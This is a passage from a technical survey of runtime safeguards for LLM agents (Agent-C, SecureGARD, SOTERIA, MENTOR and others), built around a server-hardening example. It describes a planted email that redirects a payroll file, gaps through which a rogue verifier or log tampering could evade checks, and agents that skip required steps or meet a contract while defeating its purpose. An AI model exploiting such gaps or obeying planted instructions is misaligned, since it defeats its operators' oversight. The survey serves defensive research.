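The last block is easy to forget, but with a default of "deny", an agent that has a duty to report but no permission to do so cannot send the report. Other rules can also block it. If the security officer works for an outside firm, FORGE's rule against emailing outsiders after reading secrets and untrusted text could block the message that R6 requires. AgenticRei also denies every call when its engine fails, which is safe for R1 but stops the report under R6.

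The start and end conditions come from Kagal's specification. In the examples by Joshi and colleagues, a duty instead arises when the engine permits an action. That suits a rule such as "notify the officer after installing software". For R6, the duty would arise too early, because the engine permits the rollback before anyone knows whether it will fail, and the agent would have to report successful rollbacks too. The company therefore needs a component that reports the failure to the obligation manager. It must also give the manager the deadline. In the payments example, the 15-day limit appears only in a comment.

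Suppose a rollback on web-07 fails at 02:10. The night could go in three ways:

| Time | Duty met | Duty lapses | Duty waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Rollback fails, duty begins | Rollback fails, duty begins | Rollback fails, duty begins |
| 02:14 | Agent sends the report | Agent moves on to web-08 | Agent moves on to web-08 |
| 02:30 | No duty open | Duty still open | Company declares an incident, waiver applies |
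| 03:10 | No alarm | Manager raises the alarm | No alarm |

In the first run, the manager has to decide what counts as a report. The agent's statement that it sent one is weak evidence, and a mail server's confirmation is better. Joshi and colleagues plan to use a signed receipt from the officer's own system. In the second run, a report at 03:40 would still be useful, but the agent has broken R6.

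The outcome of the third run depends on details that R6 does not specify. If the company ends the incident at 02:50, the waiver ends and the duty applies again with twenty minutes left, unless the policy gives the agent a new hour. If the company does not declare the incident until 03:30, the agent has already missed the deadline, and the policy should state whether a late declaration excuses it.

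### Why blocking does not produce a report

In the run where the duty lapses, the agent requests nothing that R6 forbids, so the monitor has nothing to refuse. Stopping the agent would not help either because, as Schneider noted, time keeps passing.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this into a general condition. It divides events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation results from an event it can prevent. It can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because only a login would break the ban, but it cannot enforce a rule requiring delivery within three time units of a request, because a clock tick would break that rule.

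R6 has the same form as the delivery rule. With one tick per minute, and with no report or incident,

failure, 60 ticks: R6 still holds

failure, 61 ticks: the agent has broken R6

The monitor also must not stop the agent before the 61st tick, because the run still complies after 60 ticks, and Basin and colleagues require that a monitor never interfere with a compliant run.

### Three remedies

The company can block an agent's other actions until the agent has met its duty. After a failed rollback, the monitor would refuse every fix on every server until the agent has sent the report. An agent that keeps trying to work soon gets a refusal that explains what is missing, but the hold has no effect on an agent that has finished its work or crashed. The hold also leaves the remaining servers unhardened, and it must not block the report itself or an emergency repair of web-07.

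*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn the user's request into a list of required steps before the agent reads any outside material. Each step is pending, active, verified or waived. TraceGrant accepts the agent's final answer only when every mandatory step is verified or waived, and it verifies a step from the tool's result, not the agent's account of it. In 949 attacked runs of AgentDojo, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 73% without a defence. When there were no attacks, the defence lowered completion from 85% to 81%. The required steps have an order but no deadlines, so under R6 TraceGrant could prevent the night's work from being closed without a report, but could not ensure that the report arrived within the hour.

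Another component can perform the duty instead. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) distinguishes actions that an enforcer can suppress from actions that it can cause. Under the GDPR, the European privacy law, a company may have to delete a person's data. If the database gives the enforcer a delete command, the enforcer can delete the data without waiting for the application. For R6, the timer outside the agent acts as the enforcer.

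Ideally, such an enforcer acts only when the system would otherwise break the rule, so the timer waits until shortly before the deadline. The enforcer can report that a rollback on web-07 failed at 02:10, but not what the agent was trying to do. Strictly, the agent has still broken R6, which requires *the agent* to report. If the company mainly wants the officer to know, it should reword the rule so that a report must reach the officer, whoever sends it.

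The remaining option is to detect the lapse afterwards, from the manager's alarm or from the log. AgenticRei does this, guaranteeing that the duty is recorded before the agent receives the result of its action but leaving the agent to fulfil it. Detection comes too late for the officer who needed the warning, but it lets the company impose a sanction or reassign the task. A company that takes R6 seriously would use both the timer and a later check of the log, because the timer can fail too.

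### SecureGARD: actions that wait

Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, build the idea of holding an action into the verdict itself. SecureGARD classifies each proposed action as ready, waiting or forbidden. An action that exceeds what the user authorised is forbidden. For any other action, SecureGARD compares the conditions it requires with the facts verified so far:

missing = required conditions − verified facts

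If nothing is missing, the action is ready. Otherwise it waits, and the agent gets a limited chance to establish the missing fact.

In one example, a user asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora. A planted email gives an attacker's address for her and claims that somebody has already verified it. Sending a file requires a verified recipient, and the email's claim doesn't count as verification, so SecureGARD holds the action. The agent looks Dora up in the contacts and finds a different address. SecureGARD then checks the original action again and forbids it.

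Xiong and colleagues tested SecureGARD on AgentDojo and two other benchmarks of attacks on agents, ASB and AgentDyn. No attack succeeded on any of them. The other results, without a defence and with SecureGARD, were:

| Model and benchmark | Successful attacks, no defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 27.3% | 67.4% → 58.8% | 37.3% → 61.6% |
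| GPT-4o-mini, ASB | 49.1% | 51.7% → 34.8% | 37.7% → 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 50.0% | 46.7% → 20.0% | 35.7% → 22.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, AgentDojo | 2.8% | 87.3% → 61.4% | 69.9% → 69.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, ASB | 10.5% | 23.7% → 35.3% | 14.8% → 22.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, AgentDyn | 2.2% | 73.3% → 26.7% | 69.6% → 21.2% |

The number of tasks agents fail to complete because of SecureGARD varies widely. On AgentDyn, whose tools and tasks were new to SecureGARD, Qwen3.8-Flash completed almost two thirds fewer tasks with the defense, although attacks had succeeded only 2.2% of the time without it.

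The waiting verdict also contributed little to the security result. When Xiong and colleagues switched off recovery from missing conditions, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks fell by 8.3 percentage points without attacks and 9.8 points under attack, but still no attack succeeded. Much of the protection probably comes from an earlier stage that cleans up tool results before the model reads them. That stage altered something in 421 of 477 attacked runs, and the agent proposed an action that served the attacker in only 38. SecureGARD rejected or delayed such actions in 13 runs and let them through in 26, with both happening in some runs, but none of the actions achieved the attacker's goal. Waiting mainly helps the agent finish legitimate work that a plain refusal would have ended.

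In SecureGARD, an obligation is a condition to meet before an action, which fits R4 better than R6. Under R4, a fix would require a snapshot, and if there were none, the fix would wait while the agent took one. R6 can be approximated by making the next fix wait until the agent has confirmed the last one, rolled it back or reported the failure. The rule has to be indirect because SecureGARD updates its facts only after successful calls, so a failed rollback would leave them unchanged. SecureGARD also cannot express R6's one-hour limit, and Xiong and colleagues list richer rules about time as future work.

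## Agent-C: enforcing the order of steps

R4, which requires a scan, a snapshot, a fix and a rescan in that order, is easier to enforce than the duty to report in R6. An agent that skips the snapshot still has to request the fix, and software can refuse that request, but it needs an exact record of the run to do so. Language models are unreliable at tracking this kind of history. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested whether they could tell if finished traces obeyed rules about time and order, and found that they became less accurate as the events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew from 1 to 20. In the hardening job, hundreds of lines of output can separate a snapshot from the fix that depends on it, and each of the 40 servers has its own sequence.

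Agent-C uses a program to enforce the order of an agent's steps. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules about order, a solver that checks each proposed tool call against them, and a way to make the model write a different call when the first one breaks a rule.

### Rules about earlier and later calls

The language has five basic predicates, where P and Q stand for tools:

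- *Before*: every call to P needs a matching call to Q at some earlier point.
- *After*: every call to P needs a matching call to Q at some later point.
- *Seq*: the run must contain a call to P and, later, a matching call to Q.
- *Forall*: every call to P must meet a condition.
- *Exists*: at least one call to P must meet a condition.

A *Before* rule can compare the arguments of the two calls and use the output of the earlier one. It can also look up current data through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. In an online shop, for example, an agent may read an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer and that customer owns the order.

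R4 takes three rules:

```
before(
  fix(host=h, finding=f), True,
  s:snapshot(host=h2, finding=f2),
  h2 == h && f2 == f && output(s) == "ok"
) &&
before(
  snapshot(host=h, finding=f), True,
  s:scan(host=h2),
  h2 == h && contains(output(s), f)
) &&
after(
  fix(host=h, finding=f), True,
  rescan(host=h2, finding=f2),
  h2 == h && f2 == f
)
```

The agent can take a snapshot only after a scan has reported the finding, and it can apply a fix only after a successful snapshot for the same server and finding. It must rescan after the fix. "True" means a rule applies to every such call.

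Agent-C numbers the calls in a run and translates the rules into first-order logic, which can express statements about all positions or some position in the run. The snapshot rule becomes:

∀t: Fix(t, h, f) ⇒ ∃t′ < t: Snapshot(t′, h, f)

In words, for every position t with a fix for finding f on server h, there is an earlier position t′ with a successful snapshot for the same server and finding. Before a call runs, Agent-C asks Z3, an SMT solver, whether some continuation of the run could make all of this true together:

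calls so far ∧ proposed call ∧ rules

The solver allows a fix before a rescan has been run, because the agent can still run one. But if the agent took no snapshot before the fix, no later step can correct that.

*Before* accepts any earlier match, however old. If the snapshot rule named only the server, one evening snapshot would satisfy the rule for every fix on web-07 that night. Naming the finding as well prevents most of this, but if a fix fails and the agent tries another for the same finding, the old snapshot still counts. None of the five predicates can express "since the last change", so the company would need a read-only function that reports whether the server has changed since its latest snapshot. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data such functions read, which would not hold if two agents worked on one server.

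### A fix proposed too early

Suppose the model tries to repair the root-login setting on web-07 straight after the scan:

| Proposed call | What the rules require | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scan web-07 | Nothing | Runs and reports the root-login finding |
| Fix root-login on web-07 | An earlier snapshot, which is missing | Agent-C discards the call |
| Snapshot web-07 for root-login | An earlier scan with this finding | Runs |
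| Fix root-login on web-07 | An earlier snapshot | Runs, rescan outstanding |
| Rescan web-07 for root-login | Nothing | Runs, nothing outstanding |

Agent-C gets from the discarded fix to the snapshot in different ways, depending on the model. A language model writes a call in small pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the company runs an open-weight model itself, Agent-C can read these probabilities. It deletes the rejected call back to the name of the tool, makes the same choice less likely, and has the model continue from there. Commercial providers don't reveal all the probabilities, so with Claude or GPT, Agent-C discards the whole call and sends the prompt again. If it runs out of attempts, it adds an error message for the model to read in the next round.

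FORGE, by contrast, lets the model decide how to respond to a refusal. Both methods keep the forbidden fix from running. Agent-C also waits for the complete call before it consults the solver, and rejects an argument earlier only if it has the wrong data type. The main benefit of rewriting is that each mistake wastes fewer tokens. On shop tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, Agent-C discarded an average of 18 tokens per model invocation when it could delete and rewrite, and 257 when it had to send the prompt again. The model completed 42% of the tasks with rewriting and 37% with resending, and broke no rules with either.

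Rewriting has a drawback for auditors. A discarded call does not enter Agent-C's trace, so the trace doesn't show how often the model tried to skip the snapshot. The company would have to log rejected calls separately.

The rescan is harder to enforce. If the model writes its closing message while a rescan is still due, the solver finds that ending there would break the rule. Agent-C then ends the session with an error status, leaving the server unchecked. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally obeys the rules, but the proof does not cover runs that end with this error.

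### What the 100% was measured against

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer service benchmark that Palumbo and colleagues used to test FORGE. τ-bench has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The tests compared Agent-C with an agent that had the policy only in its prompt and with two other safeguards: DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the written policy, and AgentSpec, which applies hand-written rules with triggers and conditions. In the table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

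| Model and safeguard | Shop: kept to policy | Shop: completed | Airline: kept to policy | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 38% | 26% | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 69% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 79% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompt only | 93% | 77% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 100% | 44% |
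| GPT-5, prompt only | 92% | 71% | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 74% | 100% | 43% |

Agent-C also reached 100% with two smaller Qwen models. The stronger models gained little in completed tasks. GPT-5, for instance, completed about two more of the 50 airline tasks.

The difference was larger when the simulated customer asked for something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. In 17 such shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in four and completed the harmful request in five. With Agent-C, no model completed any harmful request.

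Kamath and colleagues translated the benchmark's policies into formal rules and counted a run as conforming if its finished trace broke none of them. Since Agent-C enforces its rules during the run, the 100% conformance mainly confirms that the software works as the proof predicts. As with FORGE, the rules may still be incomplete, and the facts they rely on may be false. For example, the policy requires the customer's explicit consent before any change to an order. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records this consent, but the model itself calls the tool. If the model misread the customer's answer, it could record consent that nobody gave, and the run would still count as conforming.

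Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a set of formal rules from the policy text. With these rules, Qwen3-8B again conformed in every ordinary shop task and completed as many tasks as it did with the hand-written rules. But one generated rule printed in the paper lets the agent read any customer's details once it has looked up some customer by email. The hand-written version requires both to be the same customer. Tasks in which customers ask only about their own orders would not expose this mistake.

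With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds without a safeguard, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. Kamath and colleagues call this delay modest, but Agent-C more than doubled the time for shop tasks with the two smaller models.

### Violations that cause no error

Rules in the prompt are a weak safeguard partly because many tools accept forbidden calls. Linux will apply a configuration change whether or not anyone took a snapshot first. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied this problem in the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, where the cancellation tool will cancel a ticket even if policy forbids it. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failed runs, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. That figure includes every kind of wrong entry, so some of these failures may not have been policy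 violations.

Conversely, a run can leave the database correct and still break the procedure, as in the FORGE tests. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) checked runs that τ²-Bench had scored as successes. In 46% of its successful runs on the telecom tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage. Similarly, a server that the agent fixed without a snapshot looks the same afterwards as one it fixed correctly.

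Reddy and colleagues added four *gates*, small programs that check a proposed change against the database and either allow it or reject it with a reason. With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a repeat with 750 runs showed almost the same gain. The share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test. Most of GPT-4o mini's gain came from tasks in which a gate had rejected a change. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without gates, because the gate checks the booking record instead of relying on what the customer says.

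The individual gates were of very uneven quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's own solution also avoids the change. They tested five gates, one of which they left out of the final set:

| Gate | Rejections | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets must qualify for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| The agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Bags must match the allowance | 42 | 2 |
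| Basic economy rule (left out) | 18 | 15 |
| The number of passengers may not change | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate was almost always wrong, which shows that a deterministic check can be consistently wrong. The count is less informative for the rule about reading first, the closest to R4, because a change can be part of the correct solution and still come too early, just as a correct fix can be made before its snapshot is taken.

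In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection from a gate and never found a permitted way to finish. GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks after gates intervened. In the shop tasks, the tools already refuse most forbidden changes, so gates had little to add. A programming error also made the gates block corrected requests that the tools would have accepted. If a gate crashes, the software lets the call through. Letting it through avoids needless refusals in an experiment, but a hardening agent should stop when the snapshot check is not working.

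### Telling the agent what to do next

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found in *MENTOR* that agents often repeat blocked calls when a safeguard only blocks them. The agent may not know which call would be allowed. MENTOR turns a written manual into rules about order and arguments, and its refusals include a suitable next call. After a premature fix on web-07, for example, the refusal would name the snapshot as the next call. MENTOR also stops the agent from finishing while a required step is outstanding, up to a limit on the number of calls. For R4, this would give the agent another chance to rescan, which Agent-C does not provide.

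For open-weight models, MENTOR can also intervene as the model writes. It sets the probability of tokens that lead only to forbidden tools to zero and raises the probability of tokens that continue a useful call. Anand and colleagues compared this with plain text feedback on simulated bank tasks. The figures show how many tasks each model completed correctly in all five attempts:

| Model | No safeguard | Text feedback | Changed probabilities |
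|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% | 43% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 80% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6 | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Text feedback worked better with every model here. But on another benchmark, Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to follow the feedback, and changing the probabilities during generation worked better. This kind of intervention therefore seems most useful for weak models that don't act on a clear explanation.

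Order rules also don't need a solver. Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, compiles each rule into an automaton like the one for R4 and updates it after every action. It can require that the very next action after a fix be a rescan, and reject anything else. Xiao and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on written procedures from seven kinds of organisation, including banks and hospitals:

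| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The automaton enforces the rules even when the model forgets them, but it doesn't make the model more capable, and Flash-Lite with ContrAgent completed only 68% of the permitted tasks.

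### Letting the process choose the step

All these systems start from everything the model might do and remove what the rules forbid. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) proposes starting from the process instead. Many regulated companies already have formal diagrams of the permitted steps in their procedures and the transitions between them. In the paper's design, called *compliance by construction*, the diagram determines which steps are available at each point, and the model only carries them out.

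The example comes from drug manufacturing. When a raw material turns out to be contaminated, staff must record the problem, rate its severity, contain it, find the cause and propose a correction. Someone other than the investigator must approve the correction before anyone carries it out. To get the severity rating, the software gives the model the description of the problem, the relevant instructions and earlier cases. The model must answer "minor", "major" or "critical". The process moves on only after the software checks that the answer has the right form and that a critical rating leads to a report to the authorities.

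Rombach and colleagues argue that this makes skipped approvals and wrong sequences impossible. For R4, the hardening agent would have no "fix" tool until the snapshot existed. As with any monitor, the guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to change the server. Agent-C and FORGE refuse a forbidden call before it takes effect, so Rombach and colleagues overstate the contrast when they say guardrails can detect violations but not prevent them. The practical difference is that the model no longer chooses the next step, so it can't waste time trying forbidden ones. But the diagram has to cover every situation, including a snapshot that fails because the disk is full.

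Workflow software has controlled the order of steps for decades. Rombach and colleagues argue that it relied on trusted people or predictable scripts to carry out each step, whereas a language model can produce an answer that has the right form but is wrong. Their paper is a research agenda without experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the approach works in practice.

They also acknowledge that it guarantees only the structure of the work. A model can rate a serious contamination as minor at the right point in the process, or propose a correction that leaves the cause in place. The hardening agent could scan web-07, take a snapshot, apply a fix and rescan in the right order, and still choose a fix that locks out every administrator. Rombach and colleagues would send uncertain cases to a person, which helps only if the model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong.

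## Contracts: what must hold before and after each operation

R5 requires a rollback unless the finding is gone and administrators can still log in, because doing the steps in the right order does not ensure a good fix.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) builds contracts into an agent's tools. For example, a payment tool may have the precondition that the amount is positive and the postcondition that the tool returns a confirmation number. Its policy specifications cover several calls together, much like the rules in Agent-C, and can also trace where a value came from. The amount of an airline refund, for instance, must come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. A similar rule for R5 could require a rollback to use the snapshot from just before the fix, not one from last week.

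A language model drafts the contracts and specifications from the written policy, and people correct them. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks.

### Checking the plan before the run

FORGE and Agent-C check each call when the agent proposes it. SOTERIA also requires the agent to write a plan, which a program checks before any tool runs. In simplified form, a plan for R5 might look like this:

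```
START:   snap = snapshot(web-07)              -> FIX
FIX:     fix(web-07, root-login)              -> SCAN
SCAN:    found = rescan(web-07, root-login)   -> LOGIN
LOGIN:   ok = test_login(web-07)              -> DECIDE
DECIDE:  if found                             -> UNDO
         if not found and ok                  -> DONE
UNDO:    restore(web-07, snap)                -> RESTORED
```

The verifier, a program called Dafny, tries to prove that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan can never get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the specifications. This plan can get stuck. At DECIDE, the verifier has to prove

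known facts ⇒ found ∨ (¬found ∧ ok)

and this fails when "found" and "ok" are both false, which is the case where the fix worked but locked out the administrators. The model receives the error and can repair the plan by sending all remaining cases to UNDO. It gets up to eight retries. If the plan still fails, SOTERIA uses the version that passed the most checks.

Plans can't contain loops, so a plan that allows three attempts at a fix has to list the steps for each attempt separately. To keep plans short, a company can verify its standard procedures once and reuse them as sub-plans. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans passed the verifier, compared with 38 of 60 without.

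During the run, a monitor checks every call and blocks any that would break a precondition or specification. After a block, the agent looks for a permitted way forward in the plan's remaining steps. By default, it may depart from the plan as long as it breaks no specification. A strict mode allows only the calls in the plan.

### R5 as a contract

For a fix of finding f on server s, R5 becomes:

| Part | Content |
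|---|---|
| Precondition | The scanner reports f on s, a snapshot exists that is newer than the last change to s, and an administrator can log in. |
| Postcondition | A rescan no longer reports f, and an administrator can log in. |
| Rollback | If the postcondition fails, restore the snapshot and test the login again. |
| Failed rollback | Report it to the security officer under R6. |

The precondition includes the login because restoring the snapshot would not help if nobody could log in before the fix. The login test has to open a new connection, since existing ones often survive a change to the SSH settings. The rollback should run from the machine that hosts the virtual server, because a bad fix may lock out the agent too.

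A rollback can also fail through no fault of the agent, for example if the storage system has lost the snapshot. The contracts in Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent system therefore separate what the environment must supply from what the agent must then do. An auditor could use this distinction to decide whether the agent or the storage system was responsible.

If a tool's result breaks its postcondition, SOTERIA aborts the run and leaves the change in place, because it has no rollback. According to He and colleagues, the verifier relied on the postconditions, so a broken one means that nobody can trust the verified plan any more. Aborting makes sense for a booking tool, but a fix can easily fail, and an abort would then leave the administrators locked out. The plan should therefore treat a failed scan or login test as an ordinary result and branch on it, as the plan above does at DECIDE. The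 postcondition for the whole procedure can then allow two outcomes, a successful fix or a restored server. The paper's own contract for cancelling a ticket similarly requires the reservation to end up either cancelled or unchanged.

The model still has to request the rollback, and a monitor can't make it do that or send the report under R6. It is safer to put the snapshot, the fix, both tests and the rollback into a single tool whose code restores the server automatically.

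### What the tests found

He et al. tested SOTERIA on the 50 airline and 114 shop tasks of τ²-Bench and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs involving files, documents and command lines. They compared it with three other safeguards and with an agent that had the policy only in its prompt. The table shows the best of these four alternatives, followed by SOTERIA. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a specification.

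| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 46% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

Agents under SOTERIA broke no specifications, while 42% to 93% of runs with the alternatives were free of violations. As with Agent-C, the perfect score was measured against the same specifications that the software enforces. The researchers also corrected some specifications and added others while auditing the results.

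The large gain for Claude Opus 4.6 in the shop tasks is partly due to its weak starting point. Without a safeguard, it completed only 54% of them even when violations didn't count against it, while the models in the FORGE tests averaged 86% on the same tasks. It ran at a low reasoning setting and often collected all the information it needed, then transferred the customer to a human. SOTERIA's plan specified which change to make.

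Most of the benefit in the airline tasks came from the monitor. With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate was 32% with an unverified plan, and verifying the plan did not change it. Adding sub-plans raised it to 38%, and adding the monitor raised it to 62%. With GPT-5.4-mini, the success rates for the same four setups were 44%, 46%, 50% and 60%. In five runs of GPT-5.4-mini with only three planning retries, SOTERIA averaged 51% and the rule-based safeguard AgentSpec averaged 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

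Agents also finished fewer tasks under strict rules. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 30% of Toolathlon tasks without a safeguard, though often with violations, and 19% with SOTERIA. In the airline tasks, planning raised GPT-5.4-mini's cost from 3 to 12.5 cents per task because SOTERIA writes a new plan each time the customer replies.

### When a change cannot be undone

A precondition can stop a bad call before it has any effect. A postcondition is checked after the change, so it limits the damage only if the company can undo the change. Restoring a snapshot brings back the old settings but erases everything the server has stored since the snapshot, such as new customer orders. It also can't recall an email or retrieve data that leaked while a firewall was open. The company can avoid some of these problems by trying the change on a copy of the server first, as Tether does with individual commands.

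A system has to decide whether to allow an irreversible change before it happens. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, which checks each action against the agent's credentials, the owner's rules and a "site action contract". The contract describes what the action does to the target system, including how risky it is and whether it can be reversed. Each check results in "permit", "review" or "deny", and the most restrictive result applies. In one example, an agent's credentials permit it to launch an advertising campaign, but the owner's rules require a review, so a person must approve the launch first.

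Under such a system, the hardening agent could edit a line in the SSH configuration by itself but would need approval to delete an old user's files. This works only if the contract describes the action correctly. If it wrongly lists the deletion as reversible, the agent deletes the files without approval. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not published results.

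### Compliance as a probability

SOTERIA's monitor blocks every call that would break a rule. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) instead treats compliance as a probability, because a language model may respond differently to the same input. Its contracts contain preconditions, hard constraints that must always hold, soft constraints that may fail briefly, and recovery steps.

Let H(t) be the share of hard constraints that hold at step t, and S(t) the share of soft ones. If the preconditions hold at the start, an agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* a contract when

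P[H(t) = 1 at every step t] ≥ p

P[whenever S(t) < 1 − δ, S is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps] ≥ p

With p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, a session must have at least a 99% chance of containing no hard violations. There must also be at least a 99% chance that whenever more than a tenth of the soft constraints fail, the agent recovers within three steps. R5's conditions would count as soft, since R5 tolerates a failed fix if a rollback follows.

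Bhardwaj's numerical example fits R5 well. Suppose the agent makes 100 fixes, each with a 99% chance of success, and a rollback repairs 95% of the failures. If the fixes are independent,

P(no failures) = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

P(every failure repaired) ≥ 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95

With rollback, one fix in 100 still fails on average, but there is at most a 5% chance that any failure remains unrepaired. The assumption of independence is doubtful here, because an agent that misunderstands one SSH setting may make the same mistake on all 40 servers.

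The contracts also limit drift, the gradual departure of an agent from its expected behaviour. A drift score D between 0 and 1 combines the share of broken constraints with a measure of how far the agent's mix of actions has moved from a reference. Bhardwaj assumes that it changes according to

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

where α is the agent's natural rate of drift, γ the strength of the correction, and σ dW random noise. It follows that D settles around an average of α/γ. The paper presents γ > α as the condition for keeping drift within bounds, but this only keeps the average below 1, which is already the highest possible score.

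In the main experiment, seven models acted as financial advisers in 420 conversations of six turns each. In half of the conversations, the model had the contract's rules in its prompt, and a monitor asked it to revise any reply that broke a soft constraint. The other half had neither. GPT-4o-mini judged every reply against 12 constraints. On average, 97.3% of hard constraints held with a contract and 96.1% without. Conversations averaged 6.15 soft violations with a contract and 0.10 without.

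Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect", arguing that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. The paper's method contradicts this, because the 0.10 figure comes from the same evaluator later checking the conversations that had no contract against the same constraints. If there had been six violations per conversation, it should have found them. Either the agents did worse with a contract, or the evaluation treated the two groups differently.

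The evidence on drift is also weak. In twelve-turn conversations, GPT-5.2's drift score stayed near 0.08 for eight turns and then rose to 0.17 by the end, so it does not appear to have settled. The experiment had no drift score for agents without a contract, so it can't show that contracts reduce drift.

### A percentage or a check on every action

With a 99% guarantee per server and independent failures, there is a 33% chance that at least one of 40 servers suffers a hard violation. A monitor that checks every call against R1 leaves no such risk, provided that its list of open servers is correct. A percentage from ordinary tests is also a poor guide to how an agent will behave under attack, because an attacker can reuse any trick that works. Statistical contracts are more useful for requirements that no program can decide, such as whether an incident report is clear.

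A comparison by He and colleagues tested SOTERIA against other safeguards, including Agent Behavioral Contracts. In the experiment, the monitor logged hard violations but did not block them, and between 52% and 93% of runs were free of violations. In the airline tasks, two of the four models had slightly more runs with violations under these contracts than with no safeguard.

Independence matters again when several agents work together. Bhardwaj calculates that a chain of five agents, each 95% reliable, with four handovers, each 98% reliable, works about 71% of the time if failures are independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) drops that assumption and measures how the agents' failures are related. This relation is most important when one agent checks another. If two agents each miss 5% of faulty fixes, 0.25% get past both when the misses are independent, but 5% do when the agents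 run on the same model and miss the same ones.

### One verifier for each contract

*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) proposes a design in which agents never check their own work. An agent proposes an action, a verifier checks the preconditions, the agent acts, and a verifier checks the postconditions. Each verifier serves only one contract, so an attacker who takes over one does not control the checks for other contracts.

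The verifier has a built-in hash of its contract, which is a short code computed from the contract's text. Any change to the text produces a different code. At each run, the verifier computes the hash of the contract it receives and compares it with the built-in one. If they differ, it stops the operation and alerts a person. An attacker therefore can't simply replace R5 with a version that leaves out the login test. The company has to rebuild the verifier when it changes R5.

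Ordinary code must perform all structural checks, such as comparing hashes, checking data formats and deciding when to alert a person. A planted line in a configuration file may mislead a language model, but it has no effect on code that compares two hashes. Models may still help with questions of meaning, such as whether a text is harmful, though the design does not guarantee that they answer correctly. Both conditions in R5 are structural, because a scanner and a login test can check them.

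ElBendary acknowledges that the arguments for the design are informal, and nobody has tested a prototype. Several of the arguments assume that no agent can alter the logs. One argument is meant to show that an attacker can't install a rogue verifier. If the replacement has a different contract, the hashes don't match, and if it has the same contract and follows the design's rules, it performs the same checks as the original. But a rogue verifier could accept the right contract and then skip the login test, which the argument excludes only by assuming that the replacement follows the rules.

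### Meeting the terms and missing the purpose

Even a perfectly enforced contract can fail to achieve its purpose. Suppose the scanner reports that the web server on web-07 accepts outdated encryption, and the agent switches the server off. The rescan finds nothing wrong and administrators can log in, so the fix meets R5, but the company's website is down.

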